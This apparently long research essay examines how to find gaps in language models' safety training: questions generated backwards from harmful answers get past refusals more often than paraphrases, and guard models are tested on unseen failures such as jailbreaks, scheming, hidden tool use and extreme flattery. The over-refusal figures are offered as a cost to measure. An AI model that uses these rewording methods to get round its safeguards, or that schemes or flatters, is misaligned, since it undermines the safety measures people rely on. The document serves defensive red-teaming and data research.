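| Model | Seeds, asked directly | Seeds, paraphrases | Seeds, answer-derived questions | Unsafe per 1,000 paraphrases | Unsafe per 1,000 answer-derived questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 67 | 89 | 22 | 36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 53 | 91 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 68 | 89 | 25 | 45 |
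| GPT-3.5 | 29 | 92 | 99 | 264 | 123 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11 | 88 | 96 | 182 | 71 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 91 | 97 | 357 | 95 |

GPT-4o safely answered every seed question and more than 96% of the answer-derived questions, but for 89 of the seeds it gave an unsafe answer to at least one derived question. In her talk *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts* (2025), Addepalli concluded that safety training generalises partly but not completely. She also said that every seed question has many natural prompts close to it in meaning that get an unsafe answer. This second claim is slightly too strong for GPT-4o, which gave no unsafe answers to the questions derived from 11 of the seeds and fewer than ten for each of another 21.

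Failures as rare as these are easy to miss. If 3 in 1,000 questions get an unsafe answer, a developer who generates only 100 questions has about a one in four chance of seeing any failures.

Besides refusals, the judge had to mark answers as safe if the question was harmless or the answer gave no specific details. So GPT-4o was probably right to answer some of the 96.4% of questions it handled safely.

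### How reliable are the counts?

The judge was GPT-4o-mini. On 300 cases that people had labelled, it missed about 23% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged about 11% of the safe ones. The models may therefore have failed more often than the table shows, but false alarms could have inflated some counts.

False alarms matter most in the columns for seeds, where wrongly flagging one answer out of 1,000 is enough to add a seed question to the count. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this would happen to about 63% of the seed questions. The real rate probably wasn't much higher, because the judge flagged none of GPT-4o's answers to the paraphrases of 33 seed questions, but it could still have been high enough to affect both the 67 and the 89.

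Counting only seed questions with at least ten unsafe answers makes the comparison much less sensitive to stray mistakes, and the difference is larger. For GPT-4o, 68 seed questions reached this threshold with answer-derived questions, compared with 38 with paraphrases.

Addepalli and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which counted a failure only if the model answered the same question unsafely at least three times out of four. An earlier version of GPT-4 failed for 82 seed questions when asked answer-derived questions and for 41 when asked paraphrases. The gap varied widely by category. For physical harm, the model failed for all ten seed questions with answer-derived questions but for only one with paraphrases. The counts were ten and eight for malware, and three and one for disinformation.

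The results don't seem to depend on one generator. When Gemini-based models wrote both the answers and the questions, 86 seed questions led to an unsafe answer from Gemma 2 9B, close to the original 91. The questions that got unsafe answers were ordinary enough for a real user to type. They averaged 101 characters, compared with 86 for the seed questions, and had no strings of improbable words.

The experiment also exposed a gap in GPT-4o's own training. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers to the seed questions, but it did write questions from harmful answers. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that safety training for answering questions doesn't carry over to generating questions from answers.

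All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures are little guide to how often current ones fail. Two of the newer models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of translated harmful requests, which suggests that refusals now generalise better to at least one kind of rewording. Questions generated from an answer are a different test, because they can be about something that isn't in the seed question.

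### Why did paraphrases find more failures in the older models?

GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Mistral gave two to four times as many unsafe answers to paraphrases as to answer-derived questions. Addepalli and colleagues think this is because the newer models had probably trained on the seed questions, which were public, while the older ones had not trained on all of them.

They base this on asking each seed question 100 times, with some randomness in the answers. The three newer models gave an unsafe answer at least once for only two or three of the 100 seed questions, while the older ones did so for between 40 and 70. A model that has trained on a seed question will usually refuse a paraphrase of it, because the paraphrase is very close to a training example. If the model hasn't trained on the seed question, it may answer both the question and a paraphrase, since they make the same harmful request.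 The older models probably failed on fewer answer-derived questions because such a question may ask about only one detail of the answer.

Addepalli and colleagues also suggest how answer-derived questions get past a refusal. They picture a safety-trained model as a filter in front of a model that would answer anything. The filter reacts to certain words in the training questions, and paraphrases tend to keep those words or close substitutes. A question derived from an answer introduces words the filter hasn't learned to connect with a refusal. In the novel example, nearly all rewordings of "How does the novel end?" will mention the ending, but the forbidden sentence leads to questions about a will, a niece or someone's handwriting.

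Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either. The newer models may be better at recognising an openly harmful request, whether or not they have seen it before. A direct test would be to train one model to refuse the seed questions and compare its failures on both sets of questions before and after training.

If the first explanation is right, the better method depends on how far training has progressed. While a model still fails on its seed questions, paraphrases will produce more failures, but most will repeat a problem the developer already knows about. The 264 failures per 1,000 paraphrases for GPT-3.5 may therefore add very little type coverage. Once the model refuses the seed questions, starting from the answers is the better way to find its remaining failures.

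### How varied were the questions?

Addepalli and colleagues measured the diversity of a set of questions as

diversity = log |det K|

where K is a table of similarities. The entry in row i and column j is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of questions i and j, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For two questions with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s².

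Suppose "How does the novel end?" and "What happens at the end of the novel?" have a similarity of 0.95. Their diversity is log(1 − 0.95²), or about −2.3. If we replace the second question with the request for a review and assume a similarity of 0.5, the diversity rises to about −0.3. Two identical questions score minus infinity. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span, and that shape is nearly flat if the embeddings point in similar directions.

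The measure only works for comparing sets of the same size. Each new question multiplies the determinant by a number between 0 and 1, so adding a question can never raise the score, even if it is completely unlike the others. The determinant is also zero if there are more questions than the embeddings have dimensions.

They measured relevance as the average similarity between the generated questions and the seed question. High relevance limits diversity, since questions that are all close to the seed question can't be far from one another. If every question has a similarity of at least 0.9 to the seed question, any two of them must have a similarity of at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62.

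The answer-derived questions were more diverse, and the paraphrases were more relevant. Addepalli and colleagues found that the two methods together cover the full range from high relevance to high diversity, which gives developers a reason to use both.

The two methods differed less in diversity among the questions that got an unsafe answer from GPT-3.5. The difference would probably be even smaller with equal numbers of questions, because larger sets score lower on diversity and more than twice as many paraphrases as answer-derived questions got unsafe answers.

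Some of the failures were also fairly close to the seed questions. For GPT-3.5, nearly 80% of seed questions had at least one failure with a similarity of 0.7 or higher. Fewer seed questions had a failure as the required similarity rose.

None of this measures type coverage. A set can score well for diversity because it has drifted to harmless questions such as "What is a will?". A translated question may also have nearly the same embedding as the original even though the model handles it differently. The determinant may be more useful for thinning a set that is already relevant. *SPARD* (2026) selects safety data with a related method, a determinantal point process, which favours subsets whose members differ. It combines this with a measure of relevance, because selecting for relevance alone often produces redundant data.

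### Does training on the missing questions help?

Some developers already add prompts that cause failures to the training data as they find them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes building a safety dataset in rounds. In each round, the developers trained a model, generated prompts that made it behave harmfully or refuse too much, and added those prompts to the data for the next round. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the final dataset for that stage of training.

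Addepalli and colleagues suggest using their questions in the same way but didn't test this. No published experiment seems to have compared a model trained on answer-derived questions with one trained on the same number of paraphrases, testing both on new questions from a different source.

The closest evidence comes from datasets that earlier projects built from harmful outputs. Zhang et al. and Shi et al. both found that generated data made a model safer than the same amount of human-made data did, although the models were small or early. Adding RefuseWeb to pretraining also helped, but Maini et al. didn't compare it with refusal dialogues written without the harmful web pages, so the improvement may come from the additional refusals rather than the source of the requests.

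López-Ávila and colleagues tested filling gaps more directly, though their gaps were harmful prompts for which the model had failed to write a refusal. One of their repairs paired each of these prompts with a general-purpose refusal borrowed from another prompt. They compared how often models trained with and without the repaired prompts refused XSTest's safe questions. When the training data also included harmless questions with answers from an outside source, the refusal rate was 25.2% with the repair and 15.2% without it. When the model had written the answers to those harmless questions itself, the rate was 4.4% with the repair and 5.2% without it. The repair's effect on over-refusal therefore depended on the rest of the training data, and López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim that any of their repairs produced a better model overall.

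Their results also show how far refusals can spread without matching examples. The harmful prompts in the training data were all about politics, but in one version the average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. The same model refused most of the safe questions in XSTest, so much of this apparent generalisation may come from refusing almost anything that looks sensitive, without learning to tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

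### Does more varied data help with unfamiliar failures?

A developer can't fill every gap, so it matters whether filling some of them helps with the rest. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this on guard models, which read a conversation and predict whether it is unsafe. Commercial guard models have trained on so much safety data that nobody can know which failures are new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a limited dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure that the dataset left out, including jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), scheming and extreme flattery.

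They set each guard model to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. At that setting, one based on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data. On the seven unfamiliar kinds, it caught an average of about 31%, ranging from none of the insecure code to 83% of the conversations in which the assistant tries to control the user. (The paper's headline average of 38.8% includes the familiar kind.)

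Feng and colleagues then added some of the unfamiliar kinds to the training data. An improvement on one kind could simply mean that it resembles another that the model has now seen, so they compared two arrangements for each kind they held back:

- They trained six guard models, each with one of the other six kinds added, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it.
- They trained a single guard model with all six kinds added.

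Both arrangements benefit from similarities between kinds, so if the single model does clearly better, it must have learned something more general from the variety itself. The table shows the percentage that guard models based on the smaller Gemma 2 2B caught for six of the seven kinds.

| Kind of failure held back | No kinds added | Any of six models | One model trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
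| Jailbreaks | 27.4 | 46.3 | 44.1 |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.1 | 16.7 | 8.0 |
| Hidden tool use | 0.0 | 7.5 | 22.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Scheming | 14.4 | 36.1 | 70.2 |
| Extreme flattery | 35.8 | 49.7 | 42.7 |

Variety helped a lot with scheming and hidden tool use, but the single model did no better, or did worse, on most of the others. Results for the 9B model were similar. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone to handle unforeseen failures.

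The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single model, though, because it can raise false alarms on only 1% of familiar safe conversations. Each of the six separate models has the same 1% limit, so together they may flag up to 6%. The single model caught more of every kind in the table than the model with no kinds added, although the difference was negligible for insecure code. More varied data therefore helped with unfamiliar failures, but mostly with those that resembled something in the data.

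This evidence about refusals is also indirect, because a guard model judges a whole conversation and most of these failures lie in what the assistant does, even though the user's question is harmless. Jailbreaks are the closest match, and for them variety had no benefit beyond similarity. If this carries over to refusals, the publisher's refusal examples about the forgery might help with questions about other crimes in the novel but do little for questions about the detective's job.

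A few examples can be enough to fill a known gap. Feng and colleagues also tried combining the guard model with a detector that measures how far a conversation is from the training data. The combination flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations because Swahili was far from that data. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's data cut this to 7.6%, and the combination still caught as many failures as before.

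### Are selected examples better than random ones?

If variety helps at all, a developer with a limited budget should do better by choosing examples that differ from one another. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, tested this with 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers. They compared prompts by recording the model's internal state after it processed each one. Prompts that used quite different tricks often produced similar states. Two questions that look like separate kinds to a person may therefore produce nearly the same state in the model, and a developer who counts kinds by wording could overestimate how many the examples cover.

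To choose a varied set, they repeatedly added the prompt that was furthest from everything already in the set:

next prompt = the i that maximises min ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖, over all j already chosen

where z is a compressed version of the model's internal state. They trained Mistral 7B on between 50 and 100 of these prompts, together with some ordinary harmless data, and compared it with the same model trained on randomly chosen prompts. The table shows the number of refusals on two tests of 2,000 harmful requests each.

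| Prompts used for training | First test, selected | First test, random | Second test, selected | Second test, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 | 382 | 363 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 | 824 | 795 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

The selected prompts did better every time, by 5 to 37 refusals (less than two percentage points), but having more prompts made a much bigger difference. On the first test, 80 selected prompts did exactly as well as 90 random ones, and on the second, ten extra random prompts always beat selection. In one case, adding ten prompts tripled refusals from 125 to 376, so results with so little data may be unstable. Selection looks worthwhile if each example is hard to produce or check, but a developer who can generate questions easily may do just as well by adding more.

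Much of the data in larger datasets appears to be redundant. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports comparable safety from 700 selected examples and from the full set of 40,000. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two models on three large safety datasets (two versions of TRIDENT, and WildJailbreak) and on 2,400 random examples from each. They found that the random samples could come close to the full datasets in safety.

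They also built their own set of 2,400 examples, called Less is Safer. For half of it, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into thousands of separate features, to find the features that safety data activates more often than general data does. They then repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new safety features per word. This amounts to maximising type coverage, with the features as the kinds. The other half pairs harmless prompts that look harmful with helpful answers.

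The next table gives average percentages over several benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama 3.1, unsafe answers | Llama 3.1, over-refusal | Qwen3.5-9B, unsafe answers | Qwen3.5-9B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 2.3 | 52.0 | 5.1 | 35.4 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 2.0 | 49.2 | 2.8 | 40.3 |
| TRIDENT-Core, random 2,400 | 3.1 | 47.8 | 4.2 | 35.3 |
| TRIDENT-Core, all 26,000 | 2.5 | 50.7 | 3.9 | 37.4 |
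| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 17.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 | 33.2 |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 10.8 | 28.5 | 10.1 | 28.5 |
| Less is Safer, 2,400 | 4.4 | 27.7 | 9.7 | 15.9 |

For TRIDENT, a random sample made models nearly as safe as the full dataset did in three of four cases. The main exception was WildJailbreak with Llama, where the full dataset cut unsafe answers from 17.7% to 10.8%.

Less is Safer had the least over-refusal for both models, but it led to more unsafe answers than random TRIDENT samples of the same size. Only half of its prompts are harmful, and the harmless half probably accounts for most of the drop in over-refusal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting for coverage. Still, the results give no sign that covering more features made the models safer than random selection did.

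But these benchmarks report averages, so they can't show whether the extra examples are redundant for rare kinds of question. The publisher's lopsided dataset, for example, has a thousand wordings of the direct question but only one request for a review. A model trained on a random tenth of that dataset would score almost as well on a typical test as one trained on all of it, but there is a 90% chance that the tenth would not include the request for a review.

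## How much of the input region can sampling reach?

If the publisher had a perfect reverse model, it would draw questions from exactly p(x|y), the distribution of questions given the sentence about the niece. With continued sampling, every question that had any chance of leading to that sentence would eventually appear. But real generators only approximate p(x|y), and developers can draw only a finite number of samples.

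An approximation can leave out questions that belong or add questions that don't. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its two directions penalise these two faults differently. If p is the true distribution and q is the generator's, then

forward KL = Σ p(x|y) log [p(x|y) / q(x|y)]

reverse KL = Σ q(x|y) log [q(x|y) / p(x|y)]

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the distributions match. Forward KL averages over the true questions, so it is high when the generator gives too little probability to a question users might ask, and infinite when it gives that question none. Reverse KL averages over the generator's questions, so it is high when the generator produces questions people would almost never ask.

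In the novel example, the five forbidden kinds of question had shares of 70%, 15%, 8%, 5% and 2%. We can treat these shares as the true distribution and compare two generators. The first never writes questions in another language or requests for reviews, but gets the proportions of the other three kinds right. The second writes all five kinds in the right proportions, but half of its output is nonsense that has a total probability of one in a million under the true distribution.

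| Generator | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out two kinds | infinite | 0.07 |
| Covers all five, but half is nonsense | 0.69 | 6.2 |

The generator that leaves out two kinds of request scores almost perfectly on reverse KL, but it is the worse of the two for refusal data because a filter can delete nonsense but can't restore the missing requests for reviews.

### Training a model to find the questions

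Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to approximate p(x|y) for one particular target model. Their investigator receives a text and writes a prompt that should make the target model produce it. Training aims to maximise

E[log p(y|x)] + β₁ H(q) − β₂ H(q, p)

where E is an average over the prompts that the investigator writes. The first term is higher when the target model is more likely to produce the text. H(q) is the entropy of the prompts, which rewards variety. H(q, p) is the average of −log p(x), which is high for unnatural prompts, so subtracting it rewards fluency.

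With both weights set to 1, the three terms combine into

E[log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log q(x|y)] = log p(y) − KL(q(x|y) ‖ p(x|y))

The investigator can't change log p(y), so maximising the objective means minimising the KL term. This is reverse KL, which can be low even when the investigator misses questions. The University of Edinburgh's teaching notes, *Variational objectives and KL Divergence*, explain that a single bell curve fitted this way to a distribution with several peaks usually settles on one and misses the others. A language model is flexible enough to cover many peaks, but the objective only weakly rewards doing so.

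Li, Chowdhury and colleagues first fine-tuned the investigator on a million pairs, each consisting of a piece of web text and the target model's continuation of it. They then used DPO to make it prefer prompts that gave the target text a higher probability. After that, the prompts worked better but were much less varied. In some runs, most of them just quoted the target text and told the model to repeat it. Such a question would be nearly useless to the publisher, since anyone who can type out the secret already knows it.

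GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace this kind of collapse to the objective itself. DPO approximately optimises an objective in which β₁ and β₂ have the same value, β. Its ideal solution gives each question a probability proportional to

p(x) × p(y|x)^(1/β)

The earlier example shows how much β matters. With β = 1, the solution is p(x|y), and "How does the novel end?" comes up between six and seven times as often as the question about the handwriting. With β = 0.1, the threefold difference in how reliably the two questions lead to the secret becomes a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The direct question is 20 times as common to begin with, so dividing by 20 shows that the question about the handwriting now comes up almost 3,000 times as often. An investigator that perfectly optimised this objective would almost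 always write whichever question worked best.

When a rare question works exactly as well as a common one, changing β also leaves the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the prior. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward for good but improbable outputs until all the good ones are equally likely. They report more varied output with no loss of quality, for language models and a model that designs molecules. They didn't test the method on generating questions from answers.

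Li, Chowdhury and colleagues dealt with the collapse by training in rounds. Each new investigator loses reward for prompts that the earlier ones were likely to write, which pushes it towards a different approach. The final system draws from all the rounds. The next table gives results for 4,096 passages that the target model wrote as continuations of ordinary web text.

| Investigator | Average log-probability of the target text | With the best of several prompts | Entropy of the prompts |
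|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on pairs only | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| After one round of DPO | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| Four rounds combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

One round of DPO more than halved the entropy. Combining four rounds raised it well above its starting level and gave the best result when the investigator had several attempts. The rounds also differed in substance, with one round's prompts putting a table of facts before the target text and another's leading into it naturally. But further rounds added little, and entropy doesn't measure how many kinds of prompt remained undiscovered.

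In this experiment, the researchers set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, so a perfect investigator would sample in proportion to p(y|x)^1.67 × p(x)^0.17 rather than from p(x|y). This greatly weakens the prior. In the novel example, the question about the handwriting would come up nearly four times as often as the direct one. This helps find questions that people forget, but how often a question appears in the output no longer reflects how common it is.

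The paper also gives some evidence that working back from a specific answer helps. In another test, on ordinary conversations, the investigator received only a description of the response it should elicit. It scored −0.70 (higher is better) when it wrote a suitable response first and then a prompt for it, and −1.13 when it wrote the prompt directly from the description. The second score was no better than that of an investigator without DPO training.

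### Sampling by small edits

*BayesPrompt* avoids this sort of collapse by not training a generator to maximise a reward. Nando Tezoh and colleagues sample from p(x|y) with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a general method for drawing from a distribution that is hard to sample directly:

1. A reverse model writes a first question from the answer.
2. The algorithm proposes a small edit, such as replacing one or two tokens, inserting one or deleting one.
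3. It compares p(y|x) × p(x) for the new question and the old one, and corrects for how likely it was to propose each edit. It always accepts an edit if the corrected ratio is at least 1, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio.
4. After many edits, the researchers keep the last question.

The comparison doesn't require p(y), which cancels out. In theory, a long enough run visits every question, including the rare ones, in proportion to p(x|y).

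In practice, the algorithm accepted only about 2% of the edits. Nando Tezoh and colleagues take this as a sign that the reverse model had given it a good starting point. But the low rate also suggests that the algorithm rarely moves far from that starting point. To turn "How does the novel end?" into a request for a review, it would have to pass through half-edited sentences that no one would write, and it would reject nearly all of them. The kind of question it ends with therefore probably depends on the reverse model's first draft, and a developer would need to run it from many separate drafts to get many kinds of question.

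The experiment doesn't show how many kinds that would produce. The researchers measured how fluent the questions were and how well they led to the answer, but not how much they varied. They also used a model with only a billion parameters, and some questions drifted from the answers they started from. One that started from the names of the two sides in the First World War got the answer "France".

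### How close do samplers get to the true distribution?

Forward KL is the natural measure of coverage, but calculating it requires samples from the true distribution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) says that drawing such samples is intractable and that this is why researchers rarely train with forward KL in reinforcement learning. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), Xun, Johnson and colleagues obtained true samples by brute force, using a model small enough to run a billion times.

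The researchers gave Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 20 real user prompts and collected 50 million responses to each. They used simple text rules to mark which responses showed each of seven behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or including a Chinese character. They then chose 21 tasks, each pairing a prompt with a behaviour. The probability of the behaviour ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 across the tasks.

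For each task, a method must build a sampler that shows the behaviour at least 10% of the time. The benchmark then compares the sampler's successful responses with the true ones, using forward KL to measure coverage and reverse KL to measure realism. One missed response would make forward KL infinite, so Xun and colleagues cap each response's contribution at 50.

None of the methods was both efficient and faithful. The low-compute methods add a system prompt that encourages the behaviour, or adjust the model's internal state, without training the model. They stopped improving at around 100,000 inferences, where an inference is roughly one response generated or scored. Fine-tuning the model on true samples caught up after about a million inferences and kept improving, and no training method from earlier research clearly beat it. But fine-tuning needs true samples, and it takes an average of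 100,000 responses to get one for a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

The differences were large. In a task where the behaviour was swearing, fine-tuning reached a forward KL of 3.1 after 3.7 million inferences, while the best method of selecting a system prompt reached 25.1 after 19,000. If the logarithms are natural, a typical true response was about 22 times less likely than it should have been with the fine-tuned sampler, and about 80 billion times less likely with the selected prompt.

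These scores treat every wording as a separate outcome, so a sampler can score badly without missing a whole kind of response. Xun and colleagues also tested a sampler that only repeated true responses from a stored set. It got the worst possible forward KL because the set contained none of the 250 responses held back for scoring. Even a large collection of perfect samples may therefore contain none of the exact wordings in the next batch, which is another reason to count kinds of response.

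In their experiments, drawing from up to 16 different system prompts, instead of picking the best one, lowered forward KL and left reverse KL about the same. This suggests that a developer could improve refusal data with little effort by combining several generators that differ from each other.

*PosteriorBench* bears only indirectly on question generation, because it keeps the prompt fixed and samples responses. Xun and colleagues note that the same approach could also sample a simulated user's prompts, which would show which prompts trigger a behaviour, but they didn't test this. Larger models don't seem to make the problem easier, since the low-compute methods also scored badly on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters.

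Training a reverse model has one advantage over the tasks in *PosteriorBench*, because every answer from a forward model gives the developer a true question-answer pair to train on. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues got their million pairs this way. But if the forward model almost never produces forbidden outputs, hardly any of the pairs will contain one, and the reverse model will have to extrapolate from harmless answers to harmful ones.

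### How much probability is still missing?

Even a perfect sampler misses whatever it hasn't drawn yet. Statisticians use the term missing mass for the total probability of the kinds that don't appear in a sample. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected missing mass after n independent draws is

Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Suppose a generator writes five kinds of question with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and a developer draws 100 questions. The rarest kind is absent with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so it adds 0.01 × 0.37 = 0.37% to the expected missing mass. The 4% kind adds another 0.07%, and the others add almost nothing. The total is only about 0.4%, even though more than a third of such samples would contain no questions of the rarest kind.

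But users may not ask questions in the same proportions as the generator. Suppose the rarest kind is the request for a review, and users learn that asking for one gets the assistant to reveal the ending. If half of real requests are now for reviews, the expected share of requests without a matching example is 0.5 × 0.37, or about 18%. That is more than 40 times as high as before, with the same dataset. The 18% is an average of two very different outcomes. Either the dataset includes a request for a review and covers nearly everything, or it doesn't and misses half of what users ask.

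Drawing more questions solves this particular problem. The generator writes the rarest kind one time in 100, so about 300 draws give a 95% chance of including it. If the generator wrote it one time in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 draws for the same chance.

A developer doesn't know these probabilities, but can estimate the missing mass from the sample. The standard method is the Good–Turing estimate:

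missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of questions drawn)

According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it goes back to work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing on wartime code breaking at Bletchley Park, which Good published in 1953. The reasoning is that a kind seen only once could easily have been missed, so many such kinds suggest that others were. The expected value of the estimate is

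Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is the formula for the expected missing mass with n − 1 in place of n. In the example, it gives 0.44%, and the expected missing mass is 0.43%.

That accuracy holds only on average. With 100 questions, the estimate is always a whole number of percentage points. In 37% of samples, the request for a review appears exactly once, and the estimate is usually 1% even though nothing is missing. In another 37%, the request doesn't appear, and the estimate is usually zero even though 1% is missing.

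Larger samples make the estimate more dependable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a known guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n)

At 95% confidence, the worst-case error is about 52 percentage points with 100 questions, 5 points with 10,000 and half a point with a million. The typical error is smaller.

The estimate applies only to the generator's distribution, however large the sample. It would still be about 0.4% even if real users switched to asking for reviews. If the generator never writes in Spanish, the estimate will fall towards zero as the sample grows, even though every Spanish question is still missing. Estimating the share for real users requires a sample of their questions.

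The formula also assumes that the draws are independent. A developer who shows the generator its earlier questions and asks for something new breaks that assumption. The sample will then contain more kinds that appear only once, and the estimate will probably be too high.

Like type and mass coverage, the estimate of missing mass depends on what counts as a kind. If 100 generated questions are all worded differently and every wording counts as a kind, each kind appears exactly once and the estimate is 100%. If only the five broad kinds count, the same questions give an estimate close to zero. Pal and colleagues found an extreme case of fine-grained sorting when they grouped 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code. About 95% of the probability was in codes with fewer than five admissions.

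Pal and colleagues also suggest multiplying each kind's probability by a weight for how serious a failure would be. The publisher could then give more weight to a question that gives away the whole ending than to one that reveals a minor detail. Weighting doesn't help with kinds nobody has thought of, since nobody can assign them a weight.

A similar method estimates how many kinds are missing, which is closer to type coverage. If f₁ kinds appear once and f₂ appear twice, the number of unseen kinds is at least roughly

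f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

*The Statistical Compass* gives the counts needed to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His known works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 appear twice. The formula gives at least 23,800 unused words, so the works contain at most about 57% of his vocabulary. Spangher and colleagues, who apply this method to prompt fragments, note that it tends to underestimate the total. A developer can use it to show that a dataset is incomplete, but a low estimate of what is missing doesn't show that the dataset is complete.

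### Why do models keep repeating themselves?

The arithmetic was based on the rarest kind making up 1% of the generator's output. For a chatbot, the share could be far lower. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models 1,100 prompts that people would answer in many different ways, such as requests for a riddle or a recommendation. Each model answered every prompt ten times, with more randomness than most services use by default, which should have favoured variety.

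The researchers counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot but new names therefore didn't count as new. They trained a classifier to make this judgement, and it agreed with people on 79 of 100 test pairs.

| Model | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 |
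| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 |

In one example, GPT-4o recommended the same car all five times. Small models gave more varied answers than large ones from the same family, but the answers weren't always good. On a score that combined variety and quality, the smallest Llama model did worse than the largest. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) reviews later research and concludes that even frontier models' answers are still much less varied than people's.

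A model that recommends the same car five times may well write the same question five times, though none of the prompts asked a model to work back from an answer. Suppose the publisher's generator behaves like GPT-4o, producing about three distinct questions in ten draws. Drawing 1,000 questions may produce fewer than 300 distinct ones, because new questions become rarer as more are drawn.

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models and found that even repetitive models produce novel poems given enough samples. Unusual requests produced more variety, in some cases close to that of human poets.

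Changing the instructions can take less compute than sampling more. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tried several ways of getting more variety from three large models. Telling the models to be original or rewording the prompt helped only slightly. Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one brought all three to roughly the variety of eight human writers. Like the steering methods from search, this uses what the generator has already written. It worked for eight answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would still work after 800.

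### What can't one answer lead to?

Drawing more samples helps reach a question only if the generator has a realistic chance of producing it. When the generator works back from a single answer, it has almost no chance of producing some questions, however well it approximates p(x|y).

Sampling most obviously misses questions that lead to an output nobody listed, such as the detective's resignation. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't account for these questions, because it applies only to questions generated from the listed outputs.

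Sampling can also easily miss other languages and formats. A reverse model that receives a short English sentence will mostly write short English questions, and seldom a request for a review, a quiz or a poem about the last chapter. Translating the target output, or rewriting it as part of a longer document, should bring out some of these, but the developer has to think of each language and format first. Spangher and colleagues' search for better prompts has a similar limitation. They combine prompt fragments from three sources to widen the search, but a change in a prompt's overall tone isn't a fragment, so their method can't find it or count it as missing.

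Long conversations are even harder to cover. Asking "And who was it?" leads the assistant to reveal the secret only if it has just been discussing the forged will, so the input that leads to the secret is the whole conversation. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues tested only single prompts, though they expect the approach to extend to conversations. With 50 kinds of question at each turn, there are more than 300 million possible sequences of five turns. A generator could write whole conversations instead of single questions, but it would reach a much smaller share of the possibilities.

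Finally, the harm can be spread over several answers that each look harmless. Suppose the publisher has released two early chapters. In one, the writer of the will crossed every t twice, and in the other, the niece does the same in her letters. A reader could ask about the will one day and the letters the next, and work out the ending from the two replies. Neither reply conveys the target output, so working back from that output won't lead to either question. The publisher could add both details to the list of forbidden outputs, but the assistant would then refuse to discuss chapters that anyone can read.

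## Which of the generated questions should be refused?

A policy can allow a question even if it leads to a forbidden output, as the logged-in editor's question about the niece's confession shows. By GPT-4's standard, more than half of the instructions that Shi and colleagues generated from harmful posts were safe to answer, so labelling them all "refuse" would have mislabelled most of them.

The right label for a question depends on whether it has a good harmless answer and whether the policy allows anyone to have the forbidden answer. For example, the publisher's files might also contain the author's home address, which the assistant must not give to anyone.

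| Kind of question | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Always calls for the forbidden answer | "What is the author's home address?" | Refuse |
| Also has a harmless answer | "What is the niece like?" | Describe her as she appears in the first chapter |
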